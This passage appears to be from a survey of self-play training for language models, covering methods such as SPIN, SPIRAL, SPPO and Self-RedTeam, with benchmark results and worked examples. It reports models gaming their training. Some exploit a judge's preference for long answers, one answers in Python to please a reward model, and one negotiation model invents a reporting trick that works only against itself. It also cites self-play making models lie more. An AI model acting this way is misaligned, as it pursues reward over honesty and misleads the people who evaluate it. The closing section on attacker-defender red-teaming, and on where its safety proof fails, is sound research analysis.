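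The DPO model scored about as well on TruthfulQA without any self-play. The choice of self-play loss doesn't seem to matter much either. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained another 7-billion-parameter model on UltraChat answers with four self-play losses, including SPIN's. After five rounds, all four had raised the TruthfulQA score from 42.62 to between 45.56 and 51.86, although two of them had hardly changed the average over ten benchmarks.

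Imitation doesn't fully explain SPIN's gain on TruthfulQA, because another pass of supervised fine-tuning also imitates the examples and raised the score by less than a point. SPIN also trains against the model's own answers, such as the invented percentages, and this apparently helped. If the examples were false, however, it would train against true answers in the same way. Chen and colleagues didn't test this directly by running SPIN on examples full of misconceptions, but their theorems predict that the TruthfulQA score would fall.

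The SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of examples caps the model's performance. A 2026 survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, likewise describes SPIN as recovering a "demonstration-level policy", meaning a model about as good as its examples.

### Making the rounds more stable

Most of SPIN's successors try to fix its instability. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, SPIN's average score peaked at 49.33 after three rounds and then fell to 48.57, hardly above the starting model's 48.42. They blame the fact that the loss depends only on the gap between two answers. If the model's answer is word for word the same as the example, the two terms cancel and the loss is log 2 whatever the weights are, so it gives no guidance at all. (This is compatible with Theorem 5.2. As long as the answers vary, the logistic loss still penalises a model for moving away from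 a perfect match.)

The gap between the example answers and the model's own answers can also widen unhelpfully. Under SPIN, both became less probable, and the gap grew only because the probability of the model's own answers fell faster.

SPACE, their alternative, scores each answer separately. If r(answer) = log [p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)] and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the loss for equal numbers of both kinds of answer is

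−log σ( r(y) ) − log σ( −r(y′) )

When the two answers are identical, this loss is smallest at r = 0, so it keeps the model where it is. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum of the loss is again p_data, and that a model that reaches p_data stays there. The average score rose in every round, to 52.43. In the chewing gum example, one complete round of SPACE would take the model from 50% to 80%, so the model would learn the same misconception, but more stably.

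An overlapping team made two other changes. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found that after one round of SPIN, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower probability. This can happen because SPIN rewards an increase relative to the old model, while a model generates text according to probability alone. Their method, T-SPIN, removes the old model from the formula. It also adds a third answer y₀, written by the model as it was before any self-play, which should score below the current model's answer:

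ℓ( log p_new(y) − log p_new(y′) ) + 0.1 × ℓ( log p_new(y′) − log p_new(y₀) )

The average over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 43.47 in five rounds. SPIN peaked at 41.14 and ended at 40.62.

The tradeoff with T-SPIN is that further training can move a model away from an exact match with the examples. Suppose the model that started at 50% on the chewing gum question has reached 80%, matching the examples. If the next round minimised the T-SPIN loss completely, the model would fall back to about 54%. That is closer to the truth in this case, but if 80% of the examples had been correct, the same step would have moved the model away from the truth.

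Li and colleagues limit the size of the reward instead. Their method, SPIF, pushes the log-ratio of each example towards a fixed positive number and that of each model answer towards a fixed negative one. SPIN's gradients, which set the size of the weight updates, started at around 10⁴ and fell to around 10⁻⁴, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. The gains over SPIN were modest. On the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, the two methods' scores differed by no more than about 1.5 points on any of the four benchmarks after three rounds. Li and colleagues write that imitation limits what any such method can achieve, however many rounds it runs.

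### Bringing back the second player

RARO, introduced in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), is again a real contest, with one language model playing both roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer next to an expert's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, the policy gets 1 if the critic picks wrongly, and a tie gives both some reward. The best tie rewards that Cai and colleagues tried on mathematics were 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy. These add up to 1.15, compared with 1 when the critic picks an answer, so the game isn't quite zero-sum. Removing the tie option lowered their smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%.

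RARO raised the score of the largest model tested, which has 7 billion parameters, from 44.2% to 57.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Repeated DPO with the expert's answer as the winner, which is close to SPIN, lowered the score to 36.9%. Training with a program that checks the final answers raised it to 66.2%.

RARO can improve reasoning because the critic compares only the answers, which leaves the policy free to develop its own reasoning. The critic can also do mathematics. An answer that contains a mistake is probably not the expert's, so training encourages the critic to look for mistakes and the policy to avoid them.

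This depends on the experts being right. In the chewing gum example, suppose the critic sees one correct answer and one that repeats the seven-year misconception. As long as the policy repeats the misconception less than 80% of the time, that answer is more likely to be the expert's, and the critic gets more reward for choosing it. Even a critic that knew the misconception was false would lose reward by choosing the correct answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a paper on combining human demonstrations with checkable rewards, notes that in RARO and similar methods the discriminator replaces the verifier entirely.

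## What do models learn from playing games against themselves?

Models learn the rules and how to win, and in most experiments so far they also get better at mathematics and reasoning tests unrelated to the game. Example answers limit how far self-play fine-tuning can improve a model, but a game doesn't need them, and the software that runs it can score as many matches as the model can play. Several control experiments suggest that most of the gain in test scores comes from something other than competition.

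### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng and colleagues chose Adversarial Taboo because software can score it. An attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, which the attacker may not say. The defender gets one guess, which must begin "I know the word!" The game is a tie if nobody has won after five turns. The secret words came from a list of the 50,000 most common words in American English, so the conversations covered a wide range of topics.

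The winner's rewards add up to 1 and the loser's to −1, and neither player gets a reward for a tie. Each turn counts 1.25 times as much as the one before it, on the assumption that the last few exchanges usually decide the game.

In one published game, the secret word was "momentum". The attacker asked which property of a ball keeps it moving in the same direction. The defender replied that it was momentum, and lost. The best reply would have been to announce the word as a guess. Even a wrong answer, such as the ball's weight, would have been better than the right one, because the game would have continued.

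The two models in the experiment, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, couldn't follow the rules reliably, so they first learned to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play. Cheng and colleagues trained them only on the winner's side of each game, because training them to make the losers' text less likely was unstable and damaged their general language ability. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instruction data (requests paired with good replies).

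| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49.17 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 |
| Imitation, then more instruction data | 51.20 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 |

The self-play rounds also use instruction data, so the fair baseline for the first round is the 51.20 score that includes such data. The first round beat it by half a point, and two more rounds added 0.9 points. The larger model's score rose from 54.21 to 56.75 in total, but imitation and instruction data alone raised it to 55.80.

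### One model in both seats

Liu and colleagues built SPIRAL, a more ambitious system, around three games. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and good players sometimes bluff. In the third game, a negotiation, players trade wheat, wood and other goods that they value differently.

One set of weights plays both sides, and the prompt states which seat the model is in. On each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move, and the software extracts the move and ignores the rest. Neither side earns anything until the game is over, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The update is the REINFORCE rule again, summed over both seats:

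change in weights ∝ Σ_seats Σ_turns (R_seat − b_game,seat) × ∇ log π(text of that turn | position, seat, game)

Each game and seat has its own baseline, a running average that moves slightly after every match:

b_game,seat ← 0.95 × b_game,seat + 0.05 × R_seat

A single baseline for both seats would be useless because the two rewards always add up to zero, so their average is zero even when one seat has an advantage. By the end of training, the first player was winning about 62% of matches, which makes its average reward about 0.25 if there are no draws. With a separate baseline for each seat, a win from the first seat then counts for +0.75 and a win from the second seat for +1.25. Without this correction, the update would keep reinforcing whatever the first player wrote, partly because it had the better seat.

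When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within roughly the first 200 of 400 training steps, until its replies contained little more than the word "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines in place, the responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients that later fell to nearly zero. The reward did nothing to prevent it, because an unexplained bet that wins the hand earns as much as a carefully reasoned one.

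### Better scores in mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one in general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. These are the averages in the March 2026 revision of their paper.

| Model | Before | Imitating expert games | SPIRAL |
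|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Base looks reliable. Over three repeated runs, SPIRAL again averaged 44.5 and imitation 39.6, each plus or minus half a point. Doubling the number of expert games did not improve the imitation score.

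Surprisingly, playing tic-tac-toe and a three-card poker game against itself can improve a language model's algebra. Liu and colleagues think this happens because habits of reasoning carry over. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as expected, since most mathematics problems don't call for it. These percentages show that the model reasons in similar ways about both, but not that it picked up the habit from poker.

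### New skills or old ones?

Another explanation is that the games mostly bring out abilities the model already had. The first three models in the table are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points. Llama, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output, gained 1.4. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B gained less than 2.

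The game records fit this explanation. Before training, the average match lasted 1.69 moves. Tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many matches were presumably ending on an invalid move. After 128 training steps, the average was 7.63. Liu and colleagues also had several models play six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The base model won 18.7% of its matches, and SPIRAL raised this to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training won 57.6%, so much of what the base model learned about playing games could apparently have come from ordinary instruction tuning.

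What the base model practised also didn't matter very much. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 on the eight benchmarks after training on Kuhn poker alone, 41.3 after tic-tac-toe alone, and 46.0 after reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers.

Self-play seems to add a little even for models that can already reason. When Liu and colleagues ran SPIRAL after the mathematics training, the average rose by about two more points. The DeepSeek model also improved slightly under SPIRAL, while imitating expert games made it worse. The reasoning results from Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and two later systems, MARSHAL and GameSmith, all come from models with between 4 and 13 billion parameters. It is unknown whether a leading model of late 2026 would gain anything from such games.

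### Would any opponent do?

If competition alone were enough, the choice of opponent shouldn't matter much. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against several opponents and then tested it on the same eight benchmarks.

| Opponent in Kuhn poker | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3, fixed | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, fixed | 33.4 |
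| The model itself | 43.4 |

Training against an opponent that moved at random collapsed altogether. Liu and colleagues included this comparison partly because random rewards can sometimes strengthen good habits that a base model already has. That didn't happen here, which is some evidence against the idea that any reward would have produced SPIRAL's gains.

All of these matches were zero-sum, so competition alone can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed opponent has fixed weaknesses, which a model can learn to exploit without learning to reason. The model's win rate against Gemini did rise from 0% to 62.5%. Self-play matches stayed difficult throughout training, with the model winning 51 to 52% of them against a slightly older copy of itself.

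The 0% win rate at the start may also matter. A model that loses every match gets the same reward each time, so R − b is close to zero and the model has little to learn from. In self-play, one seat wins every game that isn't a draw, so even a beginner gets useful feedback.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison and measured how well the skill carried over to other games. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe by self-play and another against a fixed search program. When moving first at tic-tac-toe, the copy trained against the program scored 88.0 points out of 100, and the self-play copy scored 75.3. At Connect Four, which neither had practised, the self-play copy did better, scoring 30.7 to the other's 20.4.

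The result for Kuhn poker was more extreme. A copy trained against a perfect poker player, which followed a Nash equilibrium, scored zero on every other game. Many different strategies earn exactly the same on average against such a player. The reward can therefore train a model to avoid blunders but gives little information about which of the remaining strategies is better.

### Does it have to be a competition?

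MARSHAL also included a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they give each other hints about what to play. Both earn a point for every card played correctly. Because points arrive during the game, MARSHAL adds up the rewards from each turn onwards and subtracts the average for that seat, instead of waiting for a final result. It also gives a small reward for replies in the right format, subtracts ten points for invalid ones, and favours short replies.

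Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on seven benchmarks in three settings. In the first, the models worked alone. The second used MAD, a system in which models argue over an answer and try to convince a judge. The third used AutoGen, in which models solve the problem together.

| Training game | Alone | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
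| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Training on Hanabi also improved the scores. Working alone, the Hanabi model did better than the poker model and worse than the tic-tac-toe model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for arguing and cooperative games for teamwork. The results in the table fit this pattern, except that in AutoGen the poker model did as well as the Hanabi model.

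These differences are small for tests of this size. One of the seven benchmarks, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so one question moves the seven-benchmark average by about half a point. The ten-point gain on AIME that Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract amounts to three more correct answers. The table supports the claim that all the games help a little, but it can't show which kind helps more.

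Cheng and colleagues compared Adversarial Taboo with two cooperative games in which one player asks questions to find out what the other has in mind. They concluded that the adversarial game is better for reasoning, and the final scores favour it, but most of the difference arose before any self-play. Imitating GPT-4's games of Twenty Questions lowered the average score from 49.17 to 46.43. One round of self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, close to the 1.5 points gained from the first round of Adversarial Taboo. In the other cooperative game, where the secret was always a city, self-play lowered the score by 0.7 points. Cheng and colleagues suspect that cities are too narrow a topic.

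These experiments suggest that the other player should improve along with the model and that the games should be varied. They don't show that the two players have to compete.

Competition may still shape how a model argues. In one trace from MAD, the model trained on tic-tac-toe wrote that the other side had argued for the answer 4, and that as the negative side it should look for an alternative solution and convince the judge. Yuan and colleagues count this as a good understanding of its role. The model took up its position before working out whether 4 was correct. A debate format encourages this even without game training, and one trace can't show how much the training contributed.

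### Games written by a model

Three games are not many, and each of these teams had to choose its games by hand. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used a language model to write 26 new games, then expanded these and SPIRAL's three into 336 variants. Some variants have larger boards or altered rules, and others differ only in notation.

The model that writes a game fills in the game-specific parts of a template, such as which moves are legal. Fixed code assigns the rewards and keeps each player's private information hidden. A second model then programs the same game from its written rules, without access to the first version. If the two versions produce different results in any test match, Li and colleagues throw the game out.

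Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, the student model imitates Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, including its written reasoning. In the second, the student plays against itself. With hundreds of variants, it meets each one only a few times, so SPIRAL's running averages have too little to go on. GameSmith uses a different baseline:

b = (K × ȳ + κ × m) / (K + κ)

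ȳ is the average result of the K other matches of the same game, from the same seat, in the current batch. m is a prediction from the game's rules and size, based on results in earlier batches, and κ is the weight it gets. In the main runs, κ is 4 and K is usually 4 as well. If the other four matches average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. The rule also subtracts a rough estimate of how good the player's position was at each move.

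The next table shows averages over 13 benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base starts higher here than in SPIRAL's results because the benchmarks differ. In the non-game column, the student imitated the same teacher solving ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text.

| Model | Before | Distilled, non-game | Distilled, SPIRAL's games | Distilled, GameSmith | GameSmith, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
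| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Distillation from the games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 17 points, while distillation from non-game problems raised it by 15.3. When Li and colleagues kept the teacher's moves but removed its reasoning, the average dropped to 28.8, far below the model's starting score. The student therefore seems to have benefited mainly from reading a stronger model's reasoning, with the subject of that reasoning mattering much less. On Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems beat the games by 5.8 points.

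Distilling from the games helped the 4-billion-parameter model more in mathematics than either alternative did, perhaps because some of the new games score hands with sums and remainders. Going from 4 families of games to 23, with the amount of data held constant, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Playing more matches of the same games stopped helping after about a thousand.

Self-play, the only stage in which the student itself competes, added 2.4 points, an eighth of the total gain. That gain depended on the new baseline, since self-play added only 0.2 points with SPIRAL's baselines on the same games. Li and colleagues compared several self-play runs, but they did not try training the student on the non-game problems by reinforcement learning, although the known answers to those problems could have supplied a reward. The 2.4 points might therefore come from competing, or just from more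 reinforcement learning.

### Deal or No Deal

The most direct test of competition keeps the game the same and changes only how opposed the players are. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) does this with Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items. After discussing the division, each player privately submits a list of the items they will take. If the two lists add up to the whole collection, the items count toward the score. Otherwise both players score zero.

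Call the first player's items X points and the second player's Y. The first player's reward is

R₁ = X + λY

and the second player's is the same with X and Y exchanged. With λ = 1 the players share a common goal, with λ = 0 each cares only about their own items, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

In each round, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the conversations that scored above average. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also paid people to play 1,175 games against the models.

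| Objective | Average score in self-play | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Strictly competitive (λ = −1) | always 0 | about 95% of games without a deal |

In the first two versions, the model mostly learned to complete the game. Training raised the share of games in which it reached a valid agreement with itself from 6.8% to more than 90%. But it did not become a much better negotiator. Among the semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal, scores didn't improve over the rounds, and about half of all the games still ended with an outcome that could have been better for one player without being worse for the other. As with SPIRAL's base models, much of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules.

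Under strict competition, the model learned a way of reporting deals that worked only when it played against itself. If Alice and Bob agree that she gets the books and he gets the hats, Alice should list the books and Bob the hats. The model instead listed what the other player should get. When both players do this, the lists still divide the items between them, and the software records a deal. But a person playing against the model lists their own items, so both lists name the same things and both players score zero. Results against GPT-4 didn't improve either.

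The zero-sum version gives the players little reason to agree. A player who claims every item can't score below zero, because either the lists conflict and both players score zero, or the other player has claimed nothing. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is zero, and neither should accept a deal that leaves them with a negative score. Liao and colleagues found so few games with a positive score that they also kept games that scored zero, provided they ended in an agreement. The model was therefore learning from anything that produced an agreement with a copy of itself, including the reversed lists.

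This failure shows that a model can keep improving against itself while getting no better against anyone else, even when its rewards are zero-sum. It doesn't show that strict competition is always harmful, since SPIRAL's games are strictly competitive too. In two of them, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, players can't avoid a loss by refusing to deal with each other, and SPIRAL learns from defeats as well as victories.

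### Winning and telling the truth

With the small exception of the defender's guess in Adversarial Taboo, no reward in these methods depends on whether a player's statements are true. The other rewards depend on which word someone said, who got three in a row, who won the chips, or whether two lists of items add up. MARSHAL's extra rewards concern only format and length. In GameSmith's experiments, Li and colleagues screened only one set of training data for correct answers, the non-game control.

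Winning often requires accurate reasoning. A model that misreads the board or miscounts the remaining cards will tend to lose, which may help explain why mathematics scores go up. But the reward for winning gives a model no reason to be honest with the other player. In SPIRAL's negotiation game, a player who lies about how much they need wheat earns the same reward as one who tells the truth, as long as they end up with the same goods.

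Results from the game Deal or No Deal might seem to show that honesty emerges without a judge of truth. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for messages that lied about an item's value, made an impossible proposal, or contradicted what the players had agreed. In semi-competitive games, the share of such messages dropped from 27% to 6%, and in cooperative games it dropped from 24% to 4%. They conclude that being mostly honest is a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict.

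But the measure counts lies and blunders together, and the untrained GPT-3.5 blundered constantly, inventing items and forgetting its own point values. Those conversations rarely ended in a deal, so they scored zero and dropped out of the training data. A fall in blunders could account for most of the improvement. Liao and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Mike Lewis and colleagues, which found that self-play on the same game made models lie more. Cheng and colleagues warn that they didn't study whether their models had learned to bluff or cheat. Liao and colleagues counted misleading messages only in the cooperative and semi-competitive games, not in the version where the players' interests are directly opposed.

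## What happens when a preference model or the model's own agreement decides who wins?

When a preference model decides who wins, self-play tends to move a language model towards the answers that most raters would pick, however slim the majority. When the model's agreement with its own answers decides, training tends to move it towards the answers it already gives most often. Both methods can make a model more truthful if the favoured answers are mostly true. Neither method checks whether they are, and some of the training runs described here went badly wrong while their rewards stayed high.

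### A contest between two answers

The usual way to train a model on human preferences starts with a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. Munos and colleagues replaced it with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and estimates

P(y ≻ y′) = the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′

In their method, Nash learning from human feedback, this number is the payoff of a game. Each player submits an answer. The first earns P(y ≻ y′) and the second earns 1 − P(y ≻ y′), so the payoffs always add up to one, like the win probabilities in a debate. The goal is a model π* that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

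π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

When both players use π*, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because no other model beats π* more than half the time. Both players choose from the same answers, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. The value of the game is therefore ½ for every prompt, whatever the correct answer is.

A debate judge may also lean towards the wrong answer at first, but it sees the debaters' arguments before deciding, whereas the first judgment in the preference game is final.

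### From 60% to 100%

Suppose that raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth 60% of the time, and that these are the only two possible answers. If the first player gives the falsehood with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's payoff is

½ + 0.1 × (p − q)

This rises with p whatever the opponent does, so each player does best by always giving the falsehood. The equilibrium model therefore never tells the truth, even though four in ten raters preferred it. Self-play fine-tuning on example answers would have been less extreme, since a model imitating examples that were false 60% of the time would give the falsehood 60% of the time.

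The amplification works in both directions, so if 60% of raters had preferred the truth, the equilibrium model would always give the true answer. A preference model can therefore pick out the right answer on questions where most raters recognise it.

In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, μ. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes in its summary of the method, and it satisfies

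π*(y) ∝ μ(y) × exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ )

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. In the example, the falsehood's chance of winning is always 0.1 higher than the truth's, so the odds of the falsehood end up exp(0.1/τ) times as high as in the starting model. A model that started at 50% ends at 73% if τ is 0.1, and above 99% if τ is 0.02. Whatever truthfulness survives comes from the starting model, because the contest itself only pushes towards the falsehood.

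### When preferences run in a circle

Munos and colleagues had a good reason to give up on single scores. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and three equally common kinds of rater. The first kind prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, the third prefers C to B, and each is indifferent about the other pairs. Over the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can express this, because B would need a higher score than A, A a higher score than C, and C a higher score than B.

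The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Each answer then wins exactly half its matches against the mix, so no rival can do better. If the first kind of rater were slightly less common, a reward model would score A highest and training would produce a model that always answers A, whereas the equilibrium would barely change. Munos and colleagues argue that the mix better reflects the variety of people's preferences. That is convincing if the prompt asks for a poem, but on a factual question, a model that picks evenly among three conflicting answers is right only a third of the time.

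It can do worse than that when the circle is uneven. Suppose the third option is an evasive answer, and raters choose as follows.

| Match | How often the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Confident falsehood against hedged truth | 60% |
| Hedged truth against evasive answer | 70% |
| Evasive answer against confident falsehood | 55% |

At equilibrium, the model gives the falsehood 57% of the time, the evasive answer 29% and the truth 14%. When three answers beat each other in a circle, each answer's share is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. The truth's share therefore depends on the 55% match between the falsehood and the evasive answer.

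If raters come to prefer the truth to the evasive answer 80% of the time instead of 70%, the truth's share falls to 11% and the falsehood's rises to 67%. This happens because the evasive answer, the only one that can beat the falsehood, is now riskier to play.

### Three rounds with a small referee

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned this game into a practical training method, SPPO. In theory, each round updates the model by the rule

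p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp( η × P(y ≻ p_old) )

where η is the step size. In the two-answer example with η = 10, each round multiplies the odds of the falsehood by e, about 2.7. A model that starts out giving it 10% of the time would give it 23% of the time after one round, then 45%, 69% and 86%. Each round starts from the latest model instead of the original one, so no penalty holds the model near its starting point.

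Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from T rounds approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T if each update is exact and the step size is suitable. The averaging matters when preferences are circular, because the latest model can keep shifting towards whichever answer beats the one it currently produces most often. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training against a blend of the current and original models. They prove that the latest model converges to the penalised equilibrium in an idealised version of their algorithm.

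In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Training used the best and worst answers, raising or lowering each one's probability according to how far its estimated win rate was above or below 50%. After three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for answer length, had risen from 17.1% to 28.5%.

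The score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, rose from 66.9 to 70.0, and from 51.7 to 58.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using a preference model as referee can evidently make a language model more truthful by this measure, presumably because people often prefer accurate answers and PairRM was trained on their choices.

PairRM, the same referee, also favored long answers. Wu and colleagues trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model with IPO, a related method that fits the difference between two answers instead of each answer's own win rate. After three rounds, PairRM preferred the IPO model's answers to SPPO's, which made the IPO model the better player by the game's payoffs. But its answers had grown from about 1,700 characters to 2,760, and its length-corrected win rate had fallen from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1%. Wu and colleagues believe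 IPO was exploiting PairRM's length bias.

Larger judge models make similar mistakes. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, so none did much better than chance. Giving them a written list of criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. The same models would probably do better on ordinary comparisons, since these were chosen to be misleading. But self-play makes any kind of answer that fools the judge more common, so the answers it produces are not an ordinary selection.

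### A challenger that earns minus the score

The methods so far take their prompts from a fixed collection. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from Meta, one model plays both a challenger, which writes the prompts, and a solver, which answers them. The solver answers each prompt several times, and a reward model scores the answers. The solver learns from how each answer's score compares with the average for its prompt, and the challenger's reward is the negative of that average.

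If answers to one instruction score 0.8 on average and answers to another score 0.4, training makes the challenger more likely to write instructions like the second. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the challenger from writing meaningless text.

The instructions did become harder. After 500 iterations, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The challenger receives the same reward for an impossible instruction as for a difficult one if the solver's answers score equally badly.

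Some of the runs eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most queries in Python, including those where code clearly didn't help. The reward model presumably gave code high scores whatever the question. Zero-sum competition didn't prevent this, because the challenger could exploit the solver's habit only by finding instructions for which the reward model gave Python low scores.

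The remedy was a second reward. The original model rated each exchange for quality on a scale from 0 to 7, and both players received the rating. Write V for the average score of the answers to an instruction, and Q for their average quality rating. The average rewards are then

- solver: V + Q
- challenger: −V + Q

The players' rewards add up to 2Q instead of zero, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The players still compete over V, but both gain from a sensible exchange. The researchers found that with this addition, training could continue effectively indefinitely. The quality rating has seven criteria, including whether the task is clear, whether the response addresses it, and whether the user will like the style, but none of them covers whether the response is true.

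Both versions improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without any training prompts. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o, the zero-sum version beat the original model 40.1% of the time, and the version with the quality reward beat it 40.6% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a collection of prompts reached 40.9%. The original model would beat itself a third of the time, since wins, ties and losses are equally likely. These runs used a different reward model from the one that led to the Python answers. The difference between the two versions is too small to show that the quality reward improves the result. The quality reward apparently helps mainly by making training last longer.

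### Safe at equilibrium

Self-RedTeam has a stronger theoretical result than any other method in this section. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu from SPIRAL's first author) trained one model as both an attacker and a defender. The attacker either disguises a harmful request, which might get a dangerous answer, or makes a harmless one sound dangerous, which might get a refusal. The defender replies, and a classifier labels the request as harmful or harmless, the reply as harmful or harmless, and the reply as a refusal or not.

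The theorem concerns a simplified zero-sum game. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model gives the defender a score r between −1 and 1. At any Nash equilibrium, r is at least zero for every possible prompt, which means that the reply is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt, which scores −1.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium value to the defender can't be higher than −1.
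3. A defender that refuses every request would score at least zero.
4. The defender could therefore do better by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that an unsafe reply always scores −1, a safe reply never scores below zero, and a refusal always counts as safe. "Safe" means whatever the reward model classifies as safe, so if it misclassifies some kind of harmful reply, the equilibrium defender can give that kind of reply to anyone who asks.

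The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. Suppose a model's reply to some prompt is unsafe one time in ten, scoring −1, and scores +1 the other nine times. Its average score of 0.8 is above zero, so the proof doesn't rule this model out.

The theorem also doesn't fully match the training. A model that refuses everything is useless, so the training reward penalises refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues describe this version as a game in which the defender isn't allowed to refuse harmless requests, and they write that the theorem still applies. But step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. A further assumption, which may be true, would repair the proof: that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge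 that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

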